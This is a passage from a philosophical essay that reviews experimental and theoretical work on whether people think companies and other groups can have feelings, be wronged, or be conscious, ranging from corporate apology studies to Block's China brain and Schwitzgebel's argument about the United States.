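These numbers are invented, but they show why finding no difference between groups and individuals doesn't establish that there is no asymmetry. Knobe wrote in Scientific American that researchers had also found the effect in Hong Kong. He was probably referring to this survey. If so, people there still preferred sentences about a group's thoughts to sentences about its feelings, and the middle row is wrong.

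Hong Kong participants may have found it a little odd to attribute feelings to anyone, in which case they weren't singling out groups, and Huebner and colleagues have good grounds for their conclusion. Or they may have found it odd only for groups, in which case they shared the American intuition, and the overall averages hid it. Separate ratings for each kind of state and each kind of subject would show which is true.

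Even if Hong Kong participants rated sentences about a company's feelings as highly as sentences about a person's, they wouldn't necessarily be especially willing to attribute feelings to companies. They might have rated sentences about individuals lower than Americans did, as the East Asian students in Kashima and colleagues' study tended to do.

### Reading English in Hong Kong

All the surveys were in English, and the Hong Kong participants were students in English-language courses at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, as Arico mentions in a note to *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*. This could distort the comparison in either direction.

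People reading a second language are often less sure what sounds odd in it. They may avoid the ends of the scale, which brings all their averages closer together and can hide a difference between groups and individuals. If the gap between thoughts and feelings did appear in Hong Kong, this narrowing can't have been extreme, but it could still have hidden a smaller difference. Sytsma and Machery's sentence about Acme eating a burrito would be a useful check, because Hong Kong students who rated it as low as Americans did would evidently be willing to use the bottom of the scale.

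Students who take university courses in English have probably absorbed more Western ideas than most people in East Asia, in which case the survey would understate the cultural difference. The language of a questionnaire can also affect the answers. *Is It Culture or Is It Language?* (Ji, Zhang and Nisbett, 2004) examined whether people group objects by category or by their relationships to one another. Bilingual Chinese participants grouped objects by relationship more than European Americans did, whether they were tested in Chinese or English. But participants from mainland China and Taiwan did so more in Chinese than in English. The task didn't involve group minds, and this effect of language may not apply to Hong Kong, but it is a good reason to repeat the survey in Chinese.

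A Chinese version would have its own problem, because ratings of naturalness partly reflect idiom. Japanese businesspeople often add "san", the polite ending for a person's name, to a company's name, which they can do without believing that the company has an inner life. Kashima and colleagues concede that their results may reflect "linguistic practice more than social ontology", that is, how people talk about groups more than what they think groups are. They consider this less likely because the three East Asian samples gave similar results in three different languages.

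The survey included the sentence "Destiny's Child is feeling insecure after its poor performance last night". Destiny's Child was a pop group of three singers, and a reader can easily take its name to mean the three women. If Hong Kong students read sentences about groups in this summative way more often than Americans did, they would see little difference between a group's feelings and an individual's. The two populations would then understand the sentences differently but might agree completely about whether a group itself can feel.

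Researchers can get past idiom to some extent by asking whether a sentence is literally meant. Huebner cites unpublished data in which Arico and colleagues had 67 people rate four sentences from 1 ("figurative") to 7 ("literal"):

| Sentence | Average |
|---|---|
| Some millionaires want lower taxes | 6.21 |
| Some corporations want lower taxes | 6.12 |
| Many corporations are overjoyed by a strong economy | 4.33 |
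| Microsoft feels sad when it loses customers | 3.25 |

Participants considered the corporations' desire for lower taxes as literal as the millionaires' (p = 0.58), and far more literal than a corporation's joy or sadness (both p < 0.001). This supports the asymmetry without relying on how natural a sentence sounds. The evidence would be stronger with a sentence about a sad millionaire, since "overjoyed by a strong economy" is a slight exaggeration whoever the subject is. Someone could also call the sentence about taxes literal while thinking only of the people who run corporations. Still, we would learn more about cultural differences by testing the same four sentences in Chinese or Japanese than by collecting another set of naturalness ratings.

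Translators would have to take particular care with emotion words. In a later project described by UMass Amherst, the anthropologist Felicity Aulino and an international team asked people in a range of cultures about the minds of humans, animals and other entities, for instance whether beetles get hungry, remember things or feel love. The researchers think that different understandings of emotion may lead people to different conclusions about human nature. If the word for regret refers mainly to a judgment in one language and to a painful feeling in another, speakers of the first may accept that a company regrets a merger while speakers of the second reject this, even though both view companies the same way.

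### Feelings in other languages

The evidence that East Asians distinguish less between individuals and groups as agents is reasonably good, since it comes from studies of both blame and language, and from several countries. The evidence that they more readily ascribe feelings to groups is much weaker, because it comes from one survey of students reading English. None of these studies suggests that the asymmetry is missing anywhere. It seems to exist in Hong Kong, and the Tokyo students in Tanibe and colleagues' study rated even close-knit groups only near the middle of the scale for experience.

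Kashima and colleagues came close to testing this in eight countries. Their list of verbs included three about feelings, "enjoyed", "feared" and "felt a pain". Answers about these didn't correlate closely with answers about thinking, wanting and intending, so the researchers calculated the reliability of their agency scale from the other six verbs. This is modest evidence that people outside America also separate thoughts from feelings. But the paper doesn't report separate averages for the three verbs, although about 660 students must have judged whether it sounds normal to say that a family, a group of friends or a whole society enjoyed or feared something or felt a pain.

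## Whether people think companies can be harmed or wronged

People say that companies get hurt, robbed and slandered, though these words cover several different things. Someone may also think it wrong to cheat a company while believing that it cannot feel pain. Yet the survey by Gray and colleagues suggests that people connect harm with the capacity to feel, in which case they should not readily see a company that seems to feel nothing as a moral patient.

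### Loss, harm, wrong and suffering

Suppose a chain of bakeries pays a mill for flour that the mill never meant to deliver. Four things might then be true of the chain:

- It has made a financial loss, because it has less money than before.
- The fraud has harmed its own interests, meaning that the chain is less able to do what it is trying to do, such as open shops in a new city.
- The mill has wronged it, by breaking a duty to the chain itself and not only to its owners or staff.
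- It is suffering, in the sense of feeling distress.

Harm and wrongdoing don't always occur together. If a rival spreads a lie about rats in a bakery chain's flour and nobody believes it, the chain loses nothing, but many people would say the rival has wronged it. If an honest competitor bakes better bread, the chain loses money although nobody has wronged it.

| | The mill's fraud | A lie nobody believes | An honest competitor | Does it require feeling? |
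|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial loss | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Harm to the chain's interests | Yes | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Being wronged | Yes, if people can have duties to a company | Yes, if people can have duties to a company | No | Disputed |
| Suffering | Only if the chain can feel | Only if the chain can feel | Only if the chain can feel | Yes |

The dispute is about whether something without feelings can have interests. If having goals is enough, the chain has interests as soon as it has plans. If interests require feelings, the fraud harms and wrongs only the people behind the chain.

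An article for the Scholars Strategy Network argues that corporations and unions lack consciousness and therefore moral standing, so whatever rights they have come entirely from the law. The philosopher Kenneth Silver has defended the possibility that corporations have moral standing because they are sentient. Vaidya (2025), in *Do Corporations Deserve Moral Consideration?*, also thinks they have moral standing, but bases it on a kind of intelligence tied to preferences rather than on sentience.

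Courts sometimes have to separate suffering from other kinds of harm. *Stakeholder-Oriented Firms Have Feelings and Moral Standing Too* (Quintelier, 2022) cites a Philippine court that refused to award a company "moral damages", which compensate for harms such as mental anguish, because corporations have "no feelings, no emotions and no sense". A court that reasons this way can still order someone who defrauded a company to repay its losses.

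### Stealing from a grocery store

Quintelier also asked ordinary people about harming a firm. In most of her experiments, participants read about Alpha, a grocery retailer. In one version, Alpha was committed to its stakeholders' welfare, so it trained its employees and worked with the community to settle conflicts. In the other, it was committed to financial performance, so it replaced employees and settled conflicts through the law. A later experiment presented similar firms on a mock website.

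Participants rated how much they thought the firm had feelings, emotions and consciousness on a scale from 1 to 7. To measure moral standing, Quintelier averaged their answers to five questions: how wrong it would be to harm the firm, how wrong it would be to steal from it, whether it deserved compassion, whether it deserved protection, and how important it would be to protect it from danger.

| | Profit-oriented firm: feelings | Profit-oriented firm: standing | Stakeholder-oriented firm: feelings | Stakeholder-oriented firm: standing |
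|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third experiment (51 people) | 3.72 | 4.82 | 4.83 | 5.62 |
| Fourth experiment (164 people) | 3.96 | 4.96 | 4.81 | 5.38 |
| Fifth experiment (185 people) | 3.62 | 4.68 | 5.08 | 5.38 |

The profit-oriented firm scored below the midpoint for feelings in all three experiments, and above it for moral standing. Evidently, people can object to harming a firm without believing that it has feelings. However, the moral standing score included a question about stealing, and someone can think theft is wrong without thinking that it wrongs the firm. The average doesn't show how much that question contributed to the score.

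The stakeholder-oriented firm scored higher on both measures. Quintelier's statistical analysis indicated that it gained moral standing largely because people attributed more feelings to it. But she didn't vary the feelings separately, and participants may have rated the firm higher on everything because they liked it.

The firm's scores for feelings, around 5, are also far above Acme's in Knobe and Prinz's study. The two studies used different samples and questions, and the participants who rated the firm had also read that it cared about people. A reader who pictures caring staff will find it easier to say that the firm has feelings.

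### Anger without sympathy

In *Corporations are Cyborgs*, Rai and Diermeier (2015) studied how people respond to companies as wrongdoers and as victims. In one experiment, which the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Are Corporations People, Too?*, participants read about either a company or an individual entrepreneur. In some stories the company or entrepreneur did something wrong, and in others someone else's crime bankrupted them. Participants rated their reactions on five-point scales.

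Participants felt angry at the company when it was the villain, but when it was the victim, they felt less sympathy for it than for the entrepreneur. They also thought that companies could have intentions but couldn't feel pain, and this difference statistically accounted for part of the gap in sympathy.

Rai and Diermeier found three exceptions across their four experiments:

- Senior executives, who had experience of leading companies, attributed more feeling to a company, and the gap in sympathy disappeared.
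- The gap also disappeared when the researchers described Google in humanlike terms.
- A sports team, which people saw as high in experience and low in agency, got more sympathy and less anger than companies did.

All three fit the idea that the more people think a company has feelings, the more they sympathise with it. But executives may also know from experience what bankruptcy does to the people in a firm, and people watch a team's players win and lose. In both cases the feelings could belong to the members.

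A participant could also feel little or no sympathy for the bankrupt company and still think that the criminal had wronged it, because sympathy is a response to suffering. Researchers would have to ask separately whether the company was wronged, and the lie about the bakeries would be a good test because it involves no loss.

The anger is easier to confirm. *We're Willing to Excuse Bad People But Not Bad Companies* (Binns, 2020) reports that people judge a company less ethical than an individual who commits the same offence. Rai and Diermeier (2018) reported that for-profit companies attract anger and admiration more easily than sympathy. They concluded that focusing on its responsibility helps a company in a crisis more than it would help an individual. A bank that has lost its customers' data would do better to explain how it will fix the problem than to present itself as the hackers' victim.

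### The people behind the company

When a company goes bankrupt, its staff lose their jobs, its owners lose their savings and its customers have to go elsewhere. Concern for the company may only be concern for these people. On this view, people don't treat companies as moral patients, and a company gets less sympathy than a person because the word "company" doesn't make people think of its staff.

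In response to the hacking story used by Cooley and colleagues, participants felt more sympathy for the 20 employees than for the company they composed. Chicago Booth's *Are Profits Passé?* describes a survey about corporate bailouts, conducted with about 6,700 US citizens on 5 May 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19. Prompting respondents to think about how responsibly big companies behave lowered support for bailouts, while explaining bailouts in terms of economic trade-offs raised it. A person can want to save an airline for the sake of the economy without thinking that anyone owes the airline help.

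Quintelier tried to measure the employees' part in her results. She asked participants how far Alpha's employees could feel, as well as Alpha itself, and estimated how much of the difference in moral standing went through each. The firm's feelings had the larger share every time:

| | Through the firm's feelings | Through the employees' feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Third experiment | 0.38 | 0.08 (not significant) |
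| Fourth experiment | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Fifth experiment | 0.37 | 0.16 |

This doesn't answer the objection that participants worry about what would happen to the employees, because she asked whether the employees can feel, which hardly anyone doubts. Someone might think it worse to steal from the friendly Alpha because its well-trained staff would lose more if it closed, and that worry wouldn't show up in a rating of whether the staff have emotions.

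A better test would ask participants about a lie published about a company that still exists in law but has no staff or customers, and whose only owner has died without heirs. If they said the lie wronged the company, they would have to be thinking of the company itself. My guess is that most people would see no wrong, but this would need testing.

### Punishing something that cannot suffer

Toyota paid a $1.2 billion fine in 2014 for knowingly selling cars with defective accelerators, but people demanded tougher penalties. They seemed more satisfied when the drug company Valeant paid about a tenth as much for overcharging patients. Tang and Gray (2018), in *CEOs imbue organizations with feelings*, suggest this may be because Valeant also fired its chief executive. People who want a wrongdoer to suffer can see distress in a fired executive, but not in a company, which has no face.

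Their first experiment tested whether a visible chief executive makes a company itself seem more capable of feeling. The 302 participants read about a manufacturer, DenComp, and saw a picture of either its headquarters or its chief executive, Will Umbach. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who saw the headquarters rated the company's capacity for feelings, emotions and desires at 3.58 on average, and those who saw Umbach rated it at 4.11. Another group rated Umbach himself, at 5.52. The picture made no significant difference to how well people thought DenComp could plan, think and act.

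Tang and Gray then studied punishment. Participants read that a firm called Wired Up had used child labour, which was technically legal, and that angry members of the public had insulted it online and sent threats. The threats depicted or were sent to either the headquarters or the chief executive. In a third experiment, the target was always a chief executive, described as either a man with a "rich inner life" or "an empty human shell".

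| | The company can feel | The threats caused suffering | Satisfaction with the punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First punishment experiment: headquarters | 4.25 | 3.84 | 2.79 |
| First punishment experiment: chief executive | 4.83 | 4.85 | 3.27 |
| Second: headquarters | 3.72 | 4.07 | 2.73 |
| Second: chief executive | 4.36 | 4.63 | 3.13 |
| Third: "empty" chief executive | 3.15 | 4.13 | 2.46 |
| Third: chief executive, no description | 3.90 | 4.64 | 2.55 |
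| Third: chief executive with a rich inner life | 5.91 | 5.04 | 2.94 |

People found the punishment more satisfying when a chief executive was involved, and a preregistered replication of the first punishment experiment, with 668 people, gave the same result. In the second experiment, the threats to the headquarters reached every manager and employee, so the result wasn't due to fewer people having read them.

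It is less clear that participants were satisfied because the company seemed to suffer. The question about suffering didn't mention the company, as Tang and Gray point out, and a man who receives threats has good reason to be afraid. The company with the sensitive chief executive also scored 5.91 for feeling, higher than Umbach scored as a human being, so many participants probably rated the man rather than the company. In the first punishment experiment, the estimated indirect effect of the chief executive on satisfaction, through the company's feelings and then its suffering, was barely above zero (95% confidence interval 0.0006 to 0.0182), so most of the effect on satisfaction must have come about in some other way.

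Satisfaction also stayed below the midpoint of 4 in every condition. Insults and threats are a strange punishment, so people may not be equally dissatisfied with a fine. But the results fit a problem that Shoemaker (2019) describes. Corporations seem to deserve angry blame but don't seem to be proper targets for it, so the anger has no outlet and fades. Michael and Szigeti found that people can blame a board as fully as they blame a person. People can do so and still feel that nothing they do to the company settles the matter. Malle writes that the perceiver may feel the limits to seeing groups as moral agents "more painfully than the agent".

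This can lead to bad decisions about punishment. Tang and Gray warn that people may be content to see one chief executive after another disgraced while the practices that caused the harm continue. A fine, or a court order to change how a factory works, may prevent more harm even if it satisfies nobody.

### Apologies

An apology normally expresses remorse, which is partly a feeling. In INSEAD Knowledge's *The Unemotional Corporation*, the legal scholar Amy Sepinwall argues that corporations cannot appreciate what it is like to be a victim or feel bad about doing wrong, and that we should therefore stop thinking of them as persons. LeBar (2019) suggests that full membership of the moral community may require the ability to exchange attitudes such as resentment with others, and that it is hard to see how a corporation could do this apart from its members.

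Tang and Gray tested apologies with a story about a restaurant, Bon Vivant, that gave more than 30 customers salmonella. Each of the 322 participants saw an apology on Twitter from the chief executive, a server or the restaurant's own account, which showed its logo. The server and the chief executive had the same name and photograph.

| | Chief executive | Server | Logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The restaurant can feel | 4.73 | 4.08 | 4.10 |
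| The apology is sincere | 4.80 | 4.33 | 4.24 |
| Willingness to forgive | 4.25 | 3.82 | 3.73 |
| The restaurant is trustworthy | 4.63 | 4.19 | 4.05 |

The server did no better than the logo, so a human face wasn't enough. Tang and Gray conclude that a chief executive embodies the company in a way that other employees don't. But unlike a server, a chief executive can also order a new kitchen, which is a good reason to take her apology more seriously regardless of what anyone feels.

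A second experiment, with a formal apology on Instagram, supports both explanations. The chief executive's apology again seemed more sincere than the logo's (5.01 against 4.65), and the restaurant's perceived ability to plan and act and its perceived ability to feel both helped to explain the difference. The effect on perceived ability to feel was small (*d* = 0.19), and Tang and Gray found it only after enlarging the sample to 601. It wasn't significant among the people they first recruited, so this part of the result needs repeating.

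People seem to look for remorse in whoever speaks for a company. *Saving face?* reports that when a representative smiled during a public apology, observers took the smile as a sign of insincerity and had less confidence in the organisation. The effect was stronger when the representative had more responsibility.

### Ants, sharks and houseplants

Nina Strohminger and Matthew Jordan (2022), in *Corporate Insecthood*, asked how much of a person a corporation seems to be. Klement, in *Corporations are ants not people*, describes a scale from 0 for a rock to 100 for a human, with questions that included whether the thing could be wronged. The average corporation scored about the same as an ant. According to Harper's Magazine (2022), Amazon most closely matched an ant, Pfizer a houseplant, Johnson & Johnson a shark and Doctors Without Borders a dolphin.

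Like the single scale of Tzelios and colleagues, the comparison combines different questions in one score, so it doesn't show whether people think an ant or a corporation can be wronged.

Ethical Systems' *Corporations Are More Insect than Person* describes other experiments by Strohminger and Jordan, which are more informative because they changed how people saw a corporation. Almost 600 participants read mission statements. A company that aimed to "think deeply" and "solve problems creatively" seemed more like a person than one that relied on algorithms and automation. Mission statements about sustainability and the community also made a company seem more like a person than ones about growth and profit.

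In another experiment, participants had to argue for or against the claim that corporations have minds. One wrote that NASA knows how to make a space shuttle although no single employee does, much the same example that Jenkins and colleagues used. Participants who argued that corporations have minds were willing to grant them, on average, more than one additional legal right.

Thinking deeply, solving problems and knowing how to build a shuttle all belong to agency. So people may grant a corporation more rights because it seems to think, even if they don't believe it has feelings. That would count against the idea that only feeling matters for moral standing, but legal rights are not the same as moral standing. A right to own property or make contracts is useful to anything that does business.

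Another explanation is that people who have just argued that corporations have minds may want to sound consistent when they are then asked about rights. Strohminger and Jordan found that arguing about an ant's mind made people more generous towards ants too. They take this to mean that people use the same standards for ants and corporations, but we would also expect this result if the exercise raised the ratings of anything.

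### Citizens United

In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the US Supreme Court struck down limits on what corporations could spend on their own political messages. According to *The Morality of Corporate Persons*, many Americans first learned from this case that corporations are legally persons, and many were outraged. Occupy Wall Street protesters declared that corporations are not persons.

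Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in his dissent that corporations have "no consciences, no beliefs, no feelings, no thoughts, no desires". Most participants in the studies of Acme would probably have agreed with him about feelings, but not about beliefs and desires.

A right to political speech may not depend on whether a corporation has a mind or can be wronged. The majority in *Citizens United* treated corporations as associations of citizens and stressed the public's interest in hearing them. Both reasons are about people, so someone could accept them while thinking that a corporation has no mind and cannot be wronged. A right to privacy is different. AT&T claimed that it had one because the company itself could be embarrassed, but the Court ruled against it a year after *Citizens United*.

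Stevens also called the ruling "a rejection of the common sense of the American people". He meant their belief that corporations could undermine self-government, which is a worry about corporations' power, not a view about whether they have minds. Ethical Systems cites a 2019 Pew Research Center survey in which most Americans in both parties said corporations had too much power.

In *The Psychology of Corporate Rights*, Mentovich, Huq and Cerf (2016) asked people directly about religious liberty, privacy and free speech in separate studies. The studies compared small family businesses with large corporations, and for-profit companies with non-profits. People were less willing to recognise a right in a company itself than in its owners or employees. We would expect this if they think of rights as protecting people, but it could also reflect political opposition to powerful companies.

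Politics affects how people judge corporations. According to PsyPost's *Why are some people less outraged by corporate misdeeds*, people usually hold something to higher standards when they give it human traits. Yet supporters of corporate personhood tend to have less egalitarian views, and the research found that people with such views were more lenient when companies did wrong. The researchers found only mixed evidence that people's perceptions of a company's mind explained this leniency. Someone may therefore support a company's right to speak because they favour business, without thinking that silencing the company would wrong it.

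## Whether these intuitions count as evidence against group consciousness

Most people deny that a company can feel happy, but they could be wrong. Still, philosophers have treated similar intuitions as evidence about the mind, mainly in arguments against functionalism, which ties mental states to a system's organisation. If such intuitions are good evidence, they also count against group consciousness; otherwise, anyone who thinks that groups feel nothing needs another reason.

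### The nation of China

To show what functionalists mean by organisation, Block (1978), in *Troubles with Functionalism*, describes a machine that sells Coke for ten cents:

| | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone inserts a nickel (5 cents) | Give nothing, go to state 2 | Give a Coke, go to state 1 |
| Someone inserts a dime (10 cents) | Give a Coke, stay in state 1 | Give a Coke and a nickel, go to state 1 |

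State 2 is whatever leads the machine to give a Coke for a nickel, and a Coke with change for a dime. It could be the position of a lever or a note in a clerk's pocket. According to the simplest kind of functionalism, pain is also a state in a table, but that table is long enough to cover everything a person might do in response to any signal from the senses.

Block then supposes that the Chinese government agrees to run a person's mind for an hour. Each of a billion citizens gets a two-way radio and a single entry from the table that describes that person. Satellites display a letter that stands for the current state. When a citizen sees the right letter and receives the right signal, he sends a signal to an artificial body and changes the letter. The body then behaves just as the person would. The argument runs as follows:

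1. If functionalism is true, anything with the same organisation as a person in pain is itself in pain.
2. The people of China and the artificial body could have that organisation for an hour.
3. The system they form would feel nothing.
4. So functionalism is false, or at least leaves something out of its account of experience.

Not every functionalist has to accept premise 1. The blog post *China brain* describes a version of functionalism, advocated by Piccinini (2020), that ties mental states to the specific mechanisms that carry out their roles in the brain. A nation of people passing radio messages may not contain any such mechanism.

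Block defends premise 2 against the complaint that a nation would think too slowly. He says we might meet intelligent aliens who seem almost lifeless until we watch them in time-lapse films. Paul and Patricia Churchland raised a harder problem. According to Sayan's *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (1987), they tried to show that an adequate simulation would need at least 10^30,000,000 people. The number is so large because each person handles only one entry in the table, and 100 million on-off signals can combine in more than 10^30,000,000 ways. Nobody can picture a crowd that large, so our reaction to a billion people may be a poor guide to it. But a defender of Block could have the citizens imitate neurons instead of table entries. A brain has about 10^11 neurons, so each citizen would manage about a hundred, and most people would probably find it just as hard to believe that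 the nation felt anything.

Premise 3 depends on intuition. When we picture a billion people with radios, it seems obvious that nobody is in pain. Block says only that there is "prima facie doubt" about the system's experiences, meaning a doubt that further reasons could remove. He supports this doubt by arguing that when the artificial body screams, the best explanation is that people designed it to imitate screams. He also thinks we should reject a doctrine with an absurd consequence unless we have independent reason to believe the consequence, can explain the absurdity away, or have good reason to believe the doctrine. He concludes that the burden of proof is on functionalists, which is weaker than a refutation.

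The people of China copy the organisation of a whole human mind, whereas a company doesn't copy anyone's. If even a perfect copy would feel nothing, then a company's much cruder organisation is no reason to think it feels. But someone who thinks the copy would feel pain can still doubt that Acme does. The surveys are only loosely relevant to premise 3, because participants judged a company that might sue a rival or build a factory, not a group that behaved exactly like a person.

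### How many people share the intuition

Huebner and colleagues argue that if the intuition that groups can't be conscious depends partly on culture, as their survey in Hong Kong suggested, merely appealing to it gives us no insight into consciousness. They suspect that our ideas about what can act shape our ideas about what can think, so people who grow up hearing that individuals make things happen may find group minds impossible for that reason alone. Huebner and colleagues also warn that people's tendency to attribute mental states to groups doesn't show that groups have them, since people also attribute intentions to moving triangles and nobody thinks the triangles really have any.

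A philosopher who accepts premise 3 can reply that the evidence is the judgment of someone who has the case clearly in mind, has distinguished feeling from thinking and has considered the objections, yet still can't believe that the system feels anything. Survey averages don't provide this evidence, because participants who rate a sentence in a few seconds have done none of this thinking. Polling the public would be a similarly poor way to test a surprising result in probability theory.

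This is a good reply to the survey, but a philosopher who gives it can no longer claim the support of ordinary people. Expert agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. Huebner reports broad agreement among philosophers and cognitive scientists that we shouldn't take talk of group minds literally, but many of them had a similar education and know the same thought experiments. A proof can show that experts in probability theory are right, but nobody has an independent way to check expert judgments about which systems feel.

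However, cultural variation doesn't show that the intuition is false. People also disagree about whether fish feel pain, and some of them must be right. At most, the Hong Kong results make the intuition less reliable as evidence, and they are too limited to support even that conclusion with much confidence.

### Whether the intuition is about the group

Premise 3 is about the whole system, but we can easily end up thinking about the citizens instead. We imagine them watching the satellites and sending signals, notice that none of them is hurt, and conclude that nothing feels pain. The same method would give the wrong answer about a human being. Leibniz imagined walking into a thinking machine as if it were a mill and finding only parts that push one another. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, points out that a visitor to the mill would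 not see consciousness, and neither would tiny people inside a human head. They would find only cells exchanging signals, even if the person were in pain.

The best reply is that philosophers can specify what they are asking, as Block does when he asks whether there is anything it is like to be the whole system, including the artificial body. A careful reader can keep that question separate from how the citizens feel, but may still be unable to imagine an answer. We can imagine a citizen's hour with a radio because we have had similar hours, but we have nothing to draw on when we try to imagine the nation's. We may only be reporting that we failed to imagine an experience, which is weaker evidence than seeing that none is there.

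Survey participants had less guidance than Block's readers, so someone who denied that Acme was in pain may have been thinking only of its staff.

### What the intuition responds to

A debunking argument explains why people hold a belief in a way that removes its value as evidence. Applied to companies, it might go like this:

1. People deny feelings to companies because companies have no face or living body and don't wince or cry.
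2. People would deny these feelings for the same reasons even if companies had them.
3. So the fact that people deny them is not evidence that companies lack them.

Schwitzgebel offers a related explanation. He thinks we have a deep prejudice, which he calls "contiguism", against treating things with scattered parts as single beings. This prejudice may even come from the way our visual system picks out objects. Levin, in *Collective Mind and Dereification of the Mental*, points to another possible source, the ordinary idea that a mind is a kind of substance. Of the theories he compares, he finds only the theory of collective minds incompatible with this idea.

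Someone who trusts the intuition could reply that bodies are relevant to consciousness, since everything we know to be conscious has a living body and a nervous system. People who look for a body may therefore be using a rough but sensible test. Huebner, quoted in List's *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2015), objects that it is just as hard to imagine a mass of neurons, blood and bones being conscious as it is to imagine a group being conscious. Block, who had anticipated this objection, grants that a "hunk of quivering gray stuff" is no more plausible as a seat of experience than a group of little men. But each of us knows from our own case that a system with a brain can have experiences, and we have no such knowledge about groups.

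Block's answer is a good reason to be cautious about anything without a brain, but it relies on what we know about brains, so someone with no intuitions about groups could use it equally well. It also doesn't show that ordinary people's judgments depend on nervous systems. Knobe and Prinz's participants were willing to say that an enchanted chair could feel happy or sad, although it had no nerves. A face may be a useful sign of feeling when we compare dogs with trees, but nobody has been able to check whether a company's lack of a face is evidence that it has no feelings.

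The debunking argument is incomplete too. Step 1 depends on experiments that haven't settled why people deny feelings to companies. If people are responding to something like the poor flow of information between employees, the argument fails. Nothing in the surveys suggests this, but few of them would have detected it.

### The United States as a test case

Schwitzgebel argues that materialists, who think that everything is ultimately material, should be prepared to accept that the United States is literally conscious. He means that it has experiences over and above those of its people. He starts from cases in which most of us would readily accept consciousness:

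1. Rabbits are conscious.
2. Aliens that behaved much as we do would be conscious, even if their bodies worked very differently.
3. Some of these aliens might have scattered bodies, or consist of smaller creatures.
4. So a scattered being made of smaller creatures could be conscious, even if it were no cleverer than a rabbit.
5. The United States has the features that materialists usually give as the reason brains are conscious.
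6. So if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

He illustrates step 3 with two imaginary species. "Supersquids" think with nodes in a thousand detachable limbs. The limbs exchange light signals while hunting in different parts of the sea. "Antheads" look like woolly mammoths and enjoy Shakespeare, but their heads contain ten million insects instead of a brain, and no single insect knows of Shakespeare. Both species converse well, and it would seem narrow-minded to deny that they feel anything just because of what is inside them.

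For step 5, he compares amounts of information. A brain has about 10^11 neurons with around 1,000 connections each, which makes 10^14 connections. The United States has about 3 × 10^8 people, and each eye has about 10^8 light-sensitive cells. If only 1/300 of what these cells receive counts as information passing between people, the total is again

3 × 10^8 × 10^8 / 300 = 10^14.

Schwitzgebel's count of the information that people in the United States exchange is generous. He includes light from surroundings that other people made, where people spend most of their time, but light from a painted wall rarely affects what the country does next. He accepts that quantity isn't enough and that the information must serve some purpose. The country does respond to threats, count its own population and announce its views on foreign affairs, and he thinks it does these things at least as intelligently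 as a small mammal would.

David Chalmers suggested to Schwitzgebel, without endorsing the idea, that the United States' abilities may come mostly from the abilities of its people and only slightly from how they are connected. A mammoth steered by two clever people in its hump would probably have no experience of its own, and a nation may be similar. Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit may also rely on a specialised part of its brain to spot a snake before the rest of the brain gets the result. This shows that consciousness is compatible with some division of labour, but not how much, and an American citizen can do far more alone than any part of a rabbit's brain.

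Schwitzgebel isn't sure he has shown that the United States is conscious. He may instead have challenged materialists to find a criterion that excludes it, or given us reason to distrust general theories of which things are conscious. In *New Paper in Draft* (2012), a blog post about an early draft of the paper, he also left open the possibility of rejecting materialism.

Schwitzgebel (2013) argues in *The Crazyist Metaphysics of Mind* that absurdity alone can't refute a theory of mind, because every well-developed theory conflicts with common sense somewhere. A materialist who thinks pain requires a brain like ours has to deny that aliens with different brains feel pain, even if they scream when hurt and write novels about their agonies. A materialist who thinks the right organisation is enough has to allow that beer cans and wire, powered by windmills, could be in pain. Schwitzgebel suspects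 that common sense is inconsistent on these questions, so that no consistent theory can satisfy all of it.

Even if he is right, violating some intuitions may be worse than violating others. We could prefer a theory that conflicts with our intuitions about a few imaginary aliens to one that implies the United States is angry. The intuition about groups would then be some evidence against group consciousness, but only as one of many intuitions, some of which must be false.

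### Conscious beings inside conscious beings

A materialist could reject step 4 by holding that one conscious being can't be part of another. Hilary Putnam stipulated a rule of this kind for pain, to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single thing that feels it. Block, though a critic of functionalism, thinks Putnam's rule excludes too much. He imagines people smaller than electrons who fly spaceships in patterns that imitate our elementary particles. If you ate food made of this matter until it made up most of your body, your synapses would work as before. Block thinks you would still feel pain, although Putnam's rule implies that you couldn't.

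François Kammerer proposed a narrower rule in 2015, which Schwitzgebel quotes and criticises in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (2016). Roughly, a whole is not conscious if the only reason it acts as though it were conscious is that some of its parts have conscious thoughts about the whole. This rule allows antheads to be conscious, because the insects don't think about the mammoth. It seems to exclude the United States, because a diplomat can't state the American position on a treaty without thinking about the United States.

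Most companies would also fail under Kammerer's rule, since a manager has to think about Acme to write its budget or apologise on its behalf. But Block's nation of China seems to pass, because a citizen who follows letters and signals needn't know that he is part of anything. If the rule is correct, it gives us a reason to deny feelings to ordinary companies, but that reason doesn't apply to Block's nation, the most famous example of a group without feelings.

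Kammerer justifies the rule by appealing to simplicity. We attribute consciousness partly to explain behaviour, so if the thoughts of Acme's managers already explain what Acme does, we shouldn't add a feeling of Acme's own. Schwitzgebel raises several objections:

- Cells could in principle explain everything a human being does, so the same reasoning might rule out human consciousness.
- The explanation in terms of the group is sometimes simpler. An army landed on a particular beach because it offered the clearest route to the capital, and listing every soldier's motives would take much longer.
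- The rule could make a group's experience flicker. Suppose Leo's work on video feeds lets a conscious group see part of an ocean trench. One day he is depressed and keeps working only because he thinks of the group. His thought about the group is now arguably necessary, so the group would stop seeing the trench until he cheered up, although the feeds hadn't changed.

Kammerer could answer the first objection as Block answered the one about grey matter. Each of us has experiences, so we have a reason to believe in human consciousness besides its use in explaining behaviour. For groups, explaining behaviour is the main reason anyone could have to believe in their consciousness, so it matters more if we can explain their behaviour without it. The case of Leo is harder to answer, because it is unclear why one man's motive should decide whether a whole group can see.

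### A denial that rests on theory

List has defended the reality of group agents with Philip Pettit, so he has no general objection to group minds. He even accepts that a group can be aware of things, in the sense that the FBI can be aware of a fact in an investigation. But he argues that existing groups probably have almost no conscious experience. He notes that Knobe and Prinz's participants seem to agree with him, but he doesn't use their answers as a premise.

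His argument depends on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. The theory links a system's degree of consciousness to a quantity called Φ ("phi"), which measures how strongly the parts of the system depend on one another. List uses a simplified definition:

1. Divide the parts into two sets, A and B.
2. Fix the starting state of A, choose that of B at random, and calculate how uncertain A's next state is, in bits.
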